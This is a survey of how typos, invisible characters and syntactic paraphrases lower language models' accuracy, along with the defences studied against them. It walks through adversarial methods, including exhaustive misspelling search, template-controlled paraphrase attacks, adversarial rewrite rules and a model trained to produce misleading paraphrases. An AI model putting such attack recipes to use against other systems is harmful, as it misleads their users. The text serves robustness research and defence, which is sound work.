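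The damage also depends on where the typo appears. Zhu and colleagues took maths problems that contained an irrelevant sentence and swapped letters either in that sentence or in an equally long part relevant to the solution. Scores fell by 2.5 points when the swaps were in the irrelevant sentence and by 21 when they were in the relevant part.

Some fragments do very little harm. Simulated text-scanning errors raised fragmentation of the maths problems to 15.4%, but Llama 3.3 70B still solved 93 of 100, compared with 95 when the text was clean. Letter swaps produced less than a third as much fragmentation but reduced the score to 79. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors produce fragments the model encountered in training. Another likely reason for the difference is that some swaps reversed the digits of a number, which changes the problem itself.

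In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by leaving numbers untouched. They tested five open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, with 17 kinds of typing and speech errors. The share of the question's original tokens that survived was the best predictor of harm, with a correlation of 0.79 with the change in accuracy. Adding new tokens beside the old ones did little damage. Hitting a neighbouring key reduced accuracy by 5.0% relative to clean questions, while a missing space, which keeps every letter, reduced it by 0.9%.

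Accuracy barely changed until about 12% of the words had typos, then fell quickly. Putting three typos in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much harm as putting one in each of half the words, presumably because a reader can still guess a word with one wrong letter. Hu and colleagues also found that fillers lowered accuracy slightly, by 2.6 points.

### How much newer models lose

Zhu and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o from 2024 and GPT-5.4 from 2026. They tested GPT-5.4 both answering at once and writing out a long chain of reasoning first. The table gives averages over the same four datasets, with 100 questions from each.

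| Model | Clean | Keyboard typos | Letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

With reasoning off, the newer model lost about as much to keyboard typos as the older one. Turning reasoning on increased the newer model's loss from 9.3 points to 14.7. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes typos more harmful because an early misreading carries through all the later steps.

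The sample is small for such a conclusion. Each figure comes from 400 answers, so the difference between two figures has a standard error of about 3 points. The 5.7-point gap between 81.5% and 75.8% is at the edge of what chance could produce. Most of the gap also comes from HellaSwag, where keyboard typos lowered the score by 23 points with reasoning on and 6 with it off. On PIQA, the drop was larger with reasoning off, at 16 points compared with 8 with it on.

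Other tests found smaller losses. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), heavy keyboard typos in French questions lowered six models' scores by 0.9 to 4.0 points, and larger models lost less. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which compared 41 open models, typos did more harm than missing punctuation, lower-case text or swapped words. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean text, 71.8%, but lost almost nine times as many points to typos as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear link between size and robustness among small open models.

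Published typo tests appear to stop at GPT-5.4, so how well later models cope is unknown.

### Invisible characters after every letter

Models look more robust and better at reasoning in tests of a much more severe attack. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tried to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot by inserting invisible Unicode characters, called variation selectors, after every letter, space and punctuation mark. The question looks normal, but a student who copies it also copies the hidden characters. With one hidden character after each letter, the word "the" becomes six tokens, three of which are noise.

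The table shows how many GSM8K problems each model solved. DeepSeek-Reasoner always reasons at length before it answers, while Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off.

| Model | Clean | 1 per character | 2 per character | 3 per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
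| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 94.8% | 66.3% | 34.3% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, not thinking | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |

Llama 3.1 70B fell from 93.6% to 10.0% with a single insertion per character, so this robustness is far from universal.

Zhuo and colleagues then tested fragmentation without typos by giving the models clean problems with every character as its own token. Qwen3-32B still solved 93.0%, compared with 95.6% normally, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 88.3% instead of 93.6%. Only small models did much worse. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. Fragmentation alone therefore can't explain why typos harm large models.

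Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, traced how this tolerance develops in OLMo-2 7B, an open model. They repeatedly tested it during training on the same text split into standard tokens and into unusual ones. In all but the last layer, its internal representations of the two versions grew more alike as training went on, although the training text contained only standard tokens. The same happened with text that contained typos.

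Changes to the text seem to do more harm when they produce wrong tokens than when they only split words into smaller ones. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible "A" after every character instead of an invisible mark, Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2% of the problems, fewer than when they inserted two. The tokeniser had merged many of the inserted letters with their neighbours into unrelated tokens. Once the researchers forced it to treat every character separately, a single "A" was no longer worse than two. Consistent with this, Altıntaş and colleagues found that tokenisers with whole-word tokens are more vulnerable to typos than those that cut text into smaller pieces. A word that is already in several pieces keeps most of them when one letter changes.

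### How models see through the noise

Models could remove the invisible characters explicitly, by a rule such as "skip every second character", or implicitly, by recovering the words in their internal layers without ever applying such a rule. Zhuo and colleagues found several signs of implicit denoising:

- **Whole words.** Qwen3-30B often wrote out the clean problem before solving it. It produced "the" as one token instead of copying "t", "h" and "e", even after an example that spelled everything out letter by letter.
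- **Length.** A rule would work equally well on long and short texts. When the researchers put a long irrelevant introduction before each problem, the thinking model's accuracy with one insertion per character fell from 57.5% to 22.3%, although the same introduction did no harm to clean problems.
- **Internal similarity.** In most layers, the representations of the clean and noisy versions were fairly similar, but they drifted apart as the text got longer.
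- **Attention.** Some attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention within a layer, concentrated on the real characters.

Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that none of these results identifies the mechanism, but the first two don't easily fit a simple rule.

Writing out the clean problem also helped. Without thinking mode, Qwen3-30B wrote it out in about two thirds of its answers and got half of those right, compared with a third of the rest. When it rewrote the problem accurately, 93% of its answers were correct. An instruction to first remove the meaningless characters raised accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%.

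### Why the two studies disagree about reasoning

Reasoning helped Qwen3 with invisible characters but seemed to hurt GPT-5.4 with typos. One probable cause is that the two kinds of noise destroy different amounts of information. Invisible characters leave every letter in place and in order, so a model can recover the full question by writing it out without them. A keyboard typo removes a letter, and if a swap turns 15 into 51, reasoning cannot recover the original number. Hu and colleagues, who kept typos out of numbers, report that extra thinking recovered almost all the accuracy lost to keyboard errors.

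Altered numbers can't explain why reasoning did so badly on HellaSwag, which is not a maths test. But that result comes from 100 questions and one model, and other results by Zhu and colleagues contradict it. When they asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, the drop in its score from keyboard typos shrank from 15 points to 7 on PIQA and from 8 to 3 on BoolQ, and hardly changed on HellaSwag. Overall, the evidence suggests that reasoning helps when a model can still recover the original wording. It would take a larger test to settle whether GPT-5.4 is an exception.

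### Correcting the text before the model reads it

The most obvious defence is to repair the spelling first. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, built a program that corrects text before it reaches a separate classifier. They tested it with BERT, a 2018 Google model, which they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Their attack tried every possible swap, deletion, insertion and neighbouring-key substitution inside the longer words of a sentence until one changed BERT's classification. One edit reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two reduced it to 24.6%. People still classified 48 of 50 altered reviews correctly.

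The word recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them. It then uses the whole sentence to predict the intended word. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation, so swapping letters between the first and last can't affect the result. For words outside the recogniser's 10,000-word vocabulary, the researchers tried three options: leaving the word as it was, using a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or replacing the word with the neutral "a".

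| Defence | No attack | One chosen edit | Two chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on random typos | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Training on successful attacks | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spell-checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser with larger second vocabulary | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
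| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The crudest option worked best, even though it got 10.6% of words wrong in a separate test and the second recogniser reduced this to 6.9%. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by what they call sensitivity. Suppose an attacker makes $n$ misspelled versions $s'_1, \dots, s'_n$ of a sentence $s$, and $W$ is the recogniser. Sensitivity is the average share of these versions that produce different inputs for the classifier:

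$$S_W = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\text{number of distinct inputs among } W(s'_1), \dots, W(s'_n)}{n}\right]$$

If 100 misspellings lead to 30 different inputs, the attacker has 30 chances to find one that misleads the classifier. Replacing every unknown word with the neutral word "a" leaves fewer chances. For BERT, sensitivity was 30.3% when unknown words stayed unchanged, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word. However, the neutral word lowers accuracy when names matter. On a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same, it reduced BERT's accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84%.

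Correction has worked less well when current language models have to solve problems. Zhu and colleagues tried several methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 questions per test. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the loss from keyboard typos on BoolQ, but that was only three questions. It lowered accuracy on maths problems with letter swaps because it sometimes replaced a misspelling with the wrong word. Asking the model to correct the text recovered half the loss from keyboard typos in maths but reduced accuracy on BoolQ from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote facts in the passages. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, recovered the whole loss from keyboard typos on BoolQ but none of the loss in the other three tests.

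The researchers also built a corrector that looks for unusual fragments and replaces them with similar dictionary words. It restored about two thirds of the damaged words, but accuracy didn't improve significantly for any of four models on either dataset. When the corrector chooses a wrong word, it removes the fragments that could have signalled an error to the model.

### Encodings that typos cannot change

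Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) took the idea of low sensitivity further in *Robust Encodings* and obtained a guarantee. They let the attacker make one edit inside every word, which allows more than 431 million versions of the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable", too many to test on BERT. They sorted 100,000 common words into clusters and replaced every word, along with its typos, with the most frequent word in its cluster. Many misspelled versions of a sentence then become the same input, leaving few enough distinct inputs for a program to check them all.

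The difficulty lies in choosing the clusters. "At" and "aunt" can both turn into "aut", so a typo can't move either word to a different cluster if both are in the same one. But then the model can't tell them apart. Jones and colleagues scored a set of clusters $C$ by

$$\Phi(C) = \gamma\, \text{Fid}(C) + (1-\gamma)\, \text{Stab}(C)$$

Stability, $\text{Stab}$, is higher when a word's typos fall into fewer clusters. Fidelity, $\text{Fid}$, is higher when frequent words stay in separate clusters. Both measures give more weight to common words. The program starts with each word in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair of clusters that improves the score most. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.3, which favours stability.

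Across six language tasks, BERT's average accuracy was 86.2% on clean text and 6.6% under typo attacks. Training on random typos raised accuracy under attack to 12.2%, the word recogniser by Pruthi and colleagues raised it to 35.3%, and robust encodings raised it to 71.3%. The true gap between robust encodings and the other defences is probably larger, because the 71.3% holds against every permitted combination of typos, while the others were tested against only a limited search for harmful ones.

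The method lowered accuracy on clean text by ten points, to 76.1%. It doesn't transfer easily to today's models, because a classifier can often ignore the difference between two similar words, but a general-purpose chatbot that has to quote, translate or calculate usually can't.

### Building robustness into the model

Training on noisy text can make a model more robust to typos without a correction step. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) damaged 40% of the words in their training data by deleting, inserting, replacing or swapping letters, in equal parts. They then tested their translation models on recorded human misspellings. When these affected 39% of the German text, noisy training raised the BLEU score from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering about half of the points lost to misspellings. For Czech,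 it recovered about a fifth. The score on clean German text fell only from 34.2 to 33.5.

Belinkov and Bisk found that training on synthetic noise did not prepare a system for natural errors. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute their better result to deletions and insertions, which the earlier study had not used. Without deletions, the German score dropped to 15.0. The training made no real difference on Reddit posts, probably because they differ from other text more in their slang, new words and emoticons than in their typos.

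The same approach failed in the table above, where training on random typos left BERT slightly worse against chosen ones. Training on noise prepares a model for typical errors, but an attacker looks for an unusual one that still works. Hu and colleagues report that brief additional training did not remove the harm from typing and speech errors in recent open models either.

A more radical solution is to replace the tokeniser with a byte-level model, which reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store it. Most English letters take one byte. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained byte-level and ordinary models of equal size. At 3 billion parameters, the byte-level model scored 99.9% on a test of spelling and word manipulation, while the ordinary model scored 80.8%. However, the byte-level model processes about four times as many units, and the ordinary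 models predicted text better for the same amount of training computation.

A model that spells well can still fail on typos, because if it is sensitive to every letter, an attacker can change any letter to mislead it. Belinkov and Bisk tested a letter-by-letter translation system that broke down under noise. Pruthi and colleagues found that one adversarially chosen edit reduced a character-level classifier's accuracy from 70.3% to 32.6%.

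*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) describes a model that keeps the tokeniser but computes each token's representation from its bytes, so that tokens with similar spellings start with similar representations. Across 110 pairs of clean and misspelled prompts, the misspellings changed this model's predictions less than an ordinary model's. Both models had only 124 million parameters, so it is not yet known whether the advantage carries over to large models.

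### Voting among several answers

Asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer requires no change to the text or the model. Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, tested this on six open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 3 families. Average accuracy on maths problems rose from 65.8% with one answer to 77.4% with 25, and most of the gain came from the first five. Voting almost eliminated the effect of light punctuation noise, but real misspellings from Wikipedia still lowered accuracy by about 8 points, regardless of the number of answers.

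Voting removes errors that differ from one answer to the next. If each of 25 independent answers had a 60% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 85% of the time. But the 25 answers come from the same model reading the same typos, so they often share the same misreading.

One of the maths problems is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each, which earns her $18. In the noisy version, "She" became "The" and "With" became "Width". The model concluded that the ducks ate the three eggs. It also ignored the four in the muffins, so it answered $26. Asking again doesn't help if the model misreads "Width four" the same way every time.

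## Syntactic paraphrase: the same question in another sentence structure

Unlike typos, a syntactic paraphrase keeps the words intact and changes how they fit together. A sentence from a film review shows how this differs from other kinds of rewording:

- Original: "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer."
- Syntactic paraphrase: "In watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure."
- Lexical paraphrase: "There is no joy in seeing a child suffer."
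- Free paraphrase: "Nobody enjoys seeing a child in pain."

The syntactic paraphrase moves a phrase to the front and keeps every word except "a", which becomes "the". The lexical paraphrase keeps the structure and replaces two words. A free paraphrase may change anything except the meaning, so if a model fails on it, we can't tell whether the new words or the new structure caused the error.

The syntactic version comes from an attack published in 2018. A classifier that had judged the original review correctly got this version wrong.

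### Rewriting a sentence to a chosen structure

*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) describes the program behind this attack. The program takes a sentence and a target structure, and tries to express the sentence's meaning in that structure.

To train it, the researchers needed millions of sentence pairs with the same meaning and different structures. They used more than 50 million pairs that two of them had produced by back-translation, or translating a text into another language and back. The original English sentences came with Czech counterparts, which a translation system turned into English. Each pair consists of an original sentence $s_1$ and a machine-translated version $s_2$.

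A parser, a program that analyses grammar, then represented each sentence's structure as a tree. In "She drove home.", the root S (sentence) divides into a noun phrase NP ("She") and a verb phrase VP ("drove home"), which divide further, down to single words. Written on one line, the tree is `(S(NP(PRP))(VP(VBD)(NP(NN)))(.))`.

Few users would want to write out such a tree, so Iyyer and colleagues defined a template as the tree's top two levels, here S → NP VP. The paraphrase about the suffering child follows the template `(S(PP)(,)(NP)(VP))`, which stands for a prepositional phrase, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase.

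The paraphraser learned to produce $s_2$ from $s_1$ and the full parse of $s_2$. It writes one token at a time, and its internal state at step $t$ is

$$h_t = \text{LSTM}([w_{t-1};\, a_t;\, z_t])$$

An LSTM is a type of network, common before today's language models, that carries a memory from one step to the next. Its input here joins three lists of numbers: $w_{t-1}$ represents the previous token, $a_t$ summarises the parts of the original sentence that matter at this step, and $z_t$ does the same for the target parse. The model uses $z_t$ to control the structure of the output. When the researchers left out $z_t$, 38.6% of the outputs had the same template as the input.

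The paraphraser did badly when it received only a template, often losing the meaning and producing short, formulaic sentences. The researchers therefore trained a second network, the parse generator, to expand a template into a full parse. The complete attack works like this:

1. Parse the input sentence.
2. Pick ten templates at random from the twenty most frequent ones in the collection.
3. Let the parse generator expand each template into a full parse that suits the sentence.
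4. Let the paraphraser write a sentence with each parse.
5. Discard outputs that share too few word sequences with the original or that score too low on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.
6. Run the target model on the remaining paraphrases and check whether any of them makes it err.

The filter is necessary because many templates don't suit a given sentence. From "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes", the program produced the acceptable "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief", but a question template turned it into "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?" Even the acceptable version replaces "excellent burglar" with "great thief", so the attack is not purely syntactic. Also, only 51.6% of the paraphrases matched the requested template exactly.

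### What the paraphrases broke and what retraining repaired

Iyyer and colleagues attacked two LSTM classifiers. One judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, and the other judged entailment (whether one short sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). For comparison, they also tried the ten most probable outputs of plain back-translation. They counted an example as broken if the classifier got the original right and at least one paraphrase wrong. To check whether the paraphrases were valid, they showed crowd workers 100 of each method's adversarial examples and counted how often the workers chose the original label.

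| Task | Paraphrases | Broken | Valid | Broken after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Controlled | 41.8% | 77.1% | 31.4% |
| Sentiment | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 20.0% |
| Entailment | Controlled | 33.8% | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| Entailment | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 11.2% |

Multiplying the share of broken examples by the share of valid paraphrases roughly corrects for faulty paraphrases. After this correction, the controlled attack breaks about 32% of the sentiment examples and back-translation about 14%. For entailment, the figures are 26% and 17%. Back-translation mostly replaced words and kept the sentence structure, so the difference suggests that unfamiliar structures were an additional weakness of these classifiers.

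The program also lost content when it changed the structure. One review called a film moody and heartbreaking before praising its natural style, and the paraphrase dropped "moody" and "heartbreaking". If a classifier labels such a paraphrase differently from the original, the cause may be the missing content rather than the new structure.

Trying ten paraphrases per sentence also makes the classifiers look more fragile than they would to an ordinary user. If each paraphrase independently had a 5% chance of misleading a classifier, about 40% of the sentences ($1 - 0.95^{10}$) would count as broken. On the other hand, the attack chooses its templates without using the classifier's responses, and an attacker who did use them would probably do better.

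Iyyer and colleagues retrained the classifiers with paraphrases of the training sentences added to the data. With controlled paraphrases, this reduced the share of broken sentiment examples by a quarter and the share of broken entailment examples by two fifths, without lowering accuracy on ordinary text. However, they made the training and test paraphrases from the same templates, so the classifiers may have become robust only to the structures in those templates.

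### Rewrite rules: a simpler alternative

One paraphrasing rule that makes a model fail on a hundred questions may be more useful for repairing the model than a hundred separate paraphrases. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presents a black-box method for finding such rules.

The method first translates a sentence $x$ into Portuguese and French and back, which gives a set of possible paraphrases $x'$, each with a probability $P(x' \mid x)$. This probability is a poor measure of quality, because the paraphrases of a sentence that has many good ones must share the probability among them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore compare it with the probability that the sentence comes back unchanged:

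$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right)$$

If a sentence comes back unchanged with probability 0.2 and as a certain paraphrase with probability 0.05, the paraphrase scores 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. The researchers used crowd workers' judgements to set the threshold for equal meaning at 0.0008, so a paraphrase can pass even if it is a thousand times less likely than the original.

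Whenever a paraphrase changes the model's answer, the program derives candidate rules from the difference. If "What color is it?" becomes "Which color is it?", one candidate replaces every "What" with "Which", and another does so only before a noun. The first would produce nonsense such as "Which is he doing?" A rule survives only if at least 90% of its rewrites keep the meaning, according to the score. From the surviving rules, the program looks for a set $R$ of at most $B$ rules that maximises

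$$\sum_{x}\ \max_{r \in R}\ S(x, r(x)) \cdot \text{Adv}(x, r(x))$$

Here $r(x)$ is the sentence after rule $r$, and $\text{Adv}$ is 1 if the rule changes the model's answer and 0 if not. Each sentence counts only once, for the most faithful rewrite that changes the answer, so a second rule that changes the answer for the same sentences adds nothing. Finally, a person reviews the rules and rejects any that change the meaning.

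The table shows how many previously correct answers some of the rules turned into errors.

| Task | Rule | New errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | "?" → "??" | 3% |
| Questions about a passage | "What is" or "What has" → "What's" | 2% |
| Questions about a picture | "What" → "Which" before a noun | 3.9% |
| Questions about a picture | "color" → "colour" | 2.2% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | "is" → "was" | 4% |
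| Sentiment of film reviews | "movie" → "film" | 2% |

The training data for the picture questions contained no questions that began with "Which", which probably explains the model's trouble with them.

People found it hard to think of such rules themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to write the most damaging rules they could. On average, a person's rules changed 3.0% of the correct answers about pictures and 3.3% of the correct sentiment judgements. The automatic rules that the same people accepted as preserving meaning changed 14.2% and 10.9%.

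Retraining on rewritten examples fixed most of these errors. The error rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4% on rewritten picture questions and from 12.6% to 3.4% on rewritten reviews, and ordinary accuracy changed little. These improvements are larger than those Iyyer and colleagues achieved, but a fixed rule is easier to learn than a family of sentence structures.

The rules in the table barely change sentence structure, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases from translation systems tend to preserve it. People who wrote adversarial versions by hand made much bigger changes, such as turning "Where is the blue van?" into "What is the blue van's location?" Their versions of the picture questions differed from the originals by an average of 18 character edits, compared with 6 for the automatic ones. Rewrite rules are therefore a weak test of syntax, though they are good for exposing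 oversights in training data.

### Tests on recent models

The two attacks from 2018 targeted models trained on little beyond the data for one task. Language models are trained on text that contains nearly every common English construction many times, so one might expect them to handle a new sentence structure.

Rewording still lowers their scores somewhat. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested two models with 7 billion parameters on 599 questions from ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science. Each model answered questions that the other had reworded. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.84 on the easy questions and from 0.89 to 0.83 on the hard ones. Mistral-7B's fell from 0.84 to 0.74 on the easy questions and from 0.75 to 0.69 on the hard ones. A drop of 0.06 means about 18 more wrong answers out of 300. Some of these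 additional errors may come from faulty paraphrases, because Navarro Carranza found some that added or left out information.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found the same tendency in a much larger test. They had GPT-4o mini reword about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks five times each, then tested 34 models on the results. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 28 models did worse on the reworded questions, five did about as well and one did better. Across the original and the five rewordings, models gave more than one answer to an average of 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. But the ranking of the models hardly changed.

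Both studies used free paraphrases. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, changed words and structure separately and tested 23 models. For the lexical version, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to replace words with synonyms. For the syntactic version, a parser first identified which of eight transformations a sentence allowed, and Llama then carried one out. The transformations include:

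- switching between active and passive
- moving a question word, as in "Which president gave it to whom?" and "To whom did which president give it?"
- switching between "gave him the book" and "gave the book to him"
- switching between "That he won surprised her" and "It surprised her that he won"

On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 points, while changing the sentence structure lowered it by 1.64. The table shows the losses, in points, for some of the models.

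| Model | Original accuracy | Loss with synonyms | Loss with new structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9% | 8.8 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 80.0% | 9.3 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.7% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface patterns of words than on grammatical structure. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the synonym version also reworded the answer options, while the syntactic version kept them unchanged. For example, one question asks about Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory. In the synonym version, this became "Ladder of necessities", which even a psychologist might hesitate over.

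Their results on SQuAD, in which models find answers in a passage, support this objection. The synonym version of this test had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged. Synonyms lowered the score by 3.38 points and new structures by 2.72, so most of the gap between the two disappeared.

On SQuAD, where guessing rarely works, larger models' scores fell less when questions were given new structures. The MMLU results seem to show the opposite, but Llama 3.2 1B scores about what guessing would give on questions with four options, so its score can hardly fall.

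Even the small loss from new sentence structures may be partly an artefact, because language models are bad at changing only the structure. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to switch sentences between active and passive without changing anything else. The models often rearranged the sentence without making the switch, added synonyms or left something out. Human annotators rejected more than half of the switched sentences that an automatic filter had accepted.

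Some evidence suggests that passives are a weakness for language models. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people were about equally accurate on active and passive sentences with the invented verb "blorked", while language models were less accurate on the passive ones. The invented verb prevented the models from relying on sentences they had seen in training, so the difference may well be smaller with familiar verbs.

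### Searching for the most harmful paraphrase

All these figures are for paraphrases that nobody chose for their effect. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write harmful paraphrases. During training, another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether each paraphrase kept the question's meaning, and those that changed it got no reward. The rest were rewarded for differing from one another and, in a second stage, for making a small question-answering model give a false answer.

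The researchers then tried the paraphrases on other models, counting only questions that a model had answered correctly in their original wording. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, a single paraphrase made GPT-5 answer 9.9% of these questions incorrectly. With five paraphrases per question, at least one led to a wrong answer on 26.0%. The corresponding error rates for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were much higher, at 38.1% and 50.3%. The paraphrase writer had trained only against a small Qwen model, so these results also show that the attack transfers to other models.

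If GPT-5's errors were spread evenly over the questions, five attempts with a 9.9% chance each would have misled it on about 41% of them. The actual figure is lower, which suggests that the errors cluster on certain fragile questions. GPT-5 answered only 55% of the original questions correctly, which indicates that many of them concern obscure facts, and it may have been unsure of some answers it got right. In such cases, the effects of wording and uncertain knowledge are hard to separate, although *Brittlebench* (2026) tries to separate brittleness from question difficulty statistically.

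These are free paraphrases, so they don't show how much of the harm came from structure. Yu and colleagues analysed the small Qwen model's errors and found that the harmful paraphrases were no longer than the harmless ones and had parse trees of about the same depth, so complicated sentences are not the main explanation for the harm.

Here too, additional training on the paraphrases raised the share of questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly in every wording, from 6.1% to 16.9%. The model improved about as much on paraphrases written by other models. The share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell slightly, from 38.3% to 35.4%, so the training made its answers more consistent without adding knowledge.

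### When a sentence pattern signals a topic

Sentence structure may affect models because it can hint at the topic. If most geography questions in the training data follow one sentence pattern, a model can learn to associate that pattern with geography. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this and whether the pattern can override the meaning.

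They describe a sentence's pattern by the order of its parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" is an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same pattern but no meaning, and in their opening example a model still answers "France".

In a controlled test, Shaib and colleagues took pairs of related names from Wikipedia, such as a place and its country or a book and its author, and linked them in sentences with a different pattern for each topic. They kept the wording neutral so that it wouldn't reveal the topic. For example, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. They trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 such examples, then asked them to complete the pairs in sentences that used either the pattern of the pair's own topic or that of another topic.

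The table gives the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model. The examples illustrate the kinds of change and are not the test sentences.

| Change | Example | Right topic's pattern | Other topic's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Where is Paris located?" | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | "Where is Paris undefined?" | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" | 0.13 | 0.24 |
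| Paraphrase | "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Using a sentence pattern from another topic cut accuracy by more than half, even though the model knew the pairs and the sentence still expressed a connection between the items in each pair. Replacing words with their opposites made no difference as long as the pattern matched the topic. The smaller models behaved similarly, so greater size did not prevent the problem.

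If the model relied only on the sequence of parts of speech, it should also have done well on the row with random words, but it scored just 0.13 there. The other topic's sentences also contained different words, which may explain some of the loss. The results therefore show that OLMo-2 relied more on the familiar form of a sentence than on its meaning, but they don't show that grammar alone was responsible.

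The training data were also extreme, since real topics don't each have their own pattern. Shaib and colleagues therefore tested models without this special training, using instruction templates from FlanV2, a public collection of training tasks. They didn't know which templates each model associated with which task, so they treated a template as familiar for an example if the model answered correctly with it, and as foreign if it didn't.

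They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms. When judging the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o scored 0.69 with familiar templates and 0.36 with foreign ones. OLMo-2 7B scored 0.85 and 0.48, and Llama-4 Maverick scored 0.33 with both. On an entailment task, GPT-4o scored 0.44 and 0.21, while Llama-4 scored 0.84 and 0.81. The researchers suggest that Llama-4 had memorised the examples.

Part of this difference comes from the method itself. A template counts as foreign because the model failed with it, so the model will probably fail again when a few words change, whatever caused the first failure. Some of the scores also seem to be based on very few answers, because Llama-4's four scores for tweets with familiar templates (0.33, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.83) are all multiples of one sixth.

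Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, because they couldn't confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. They didn't test reasoning models. The OLMo-2 experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to connect sentence patterns with topics, but how often this misleads widely used models is still unknown.

### Paraphrases that a language model wrote

Language models wrote the paraphrases in nearly all the recent tests. This could make models look more robust than they are, because such text tends to be easier for a model to predict. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, it is

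$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

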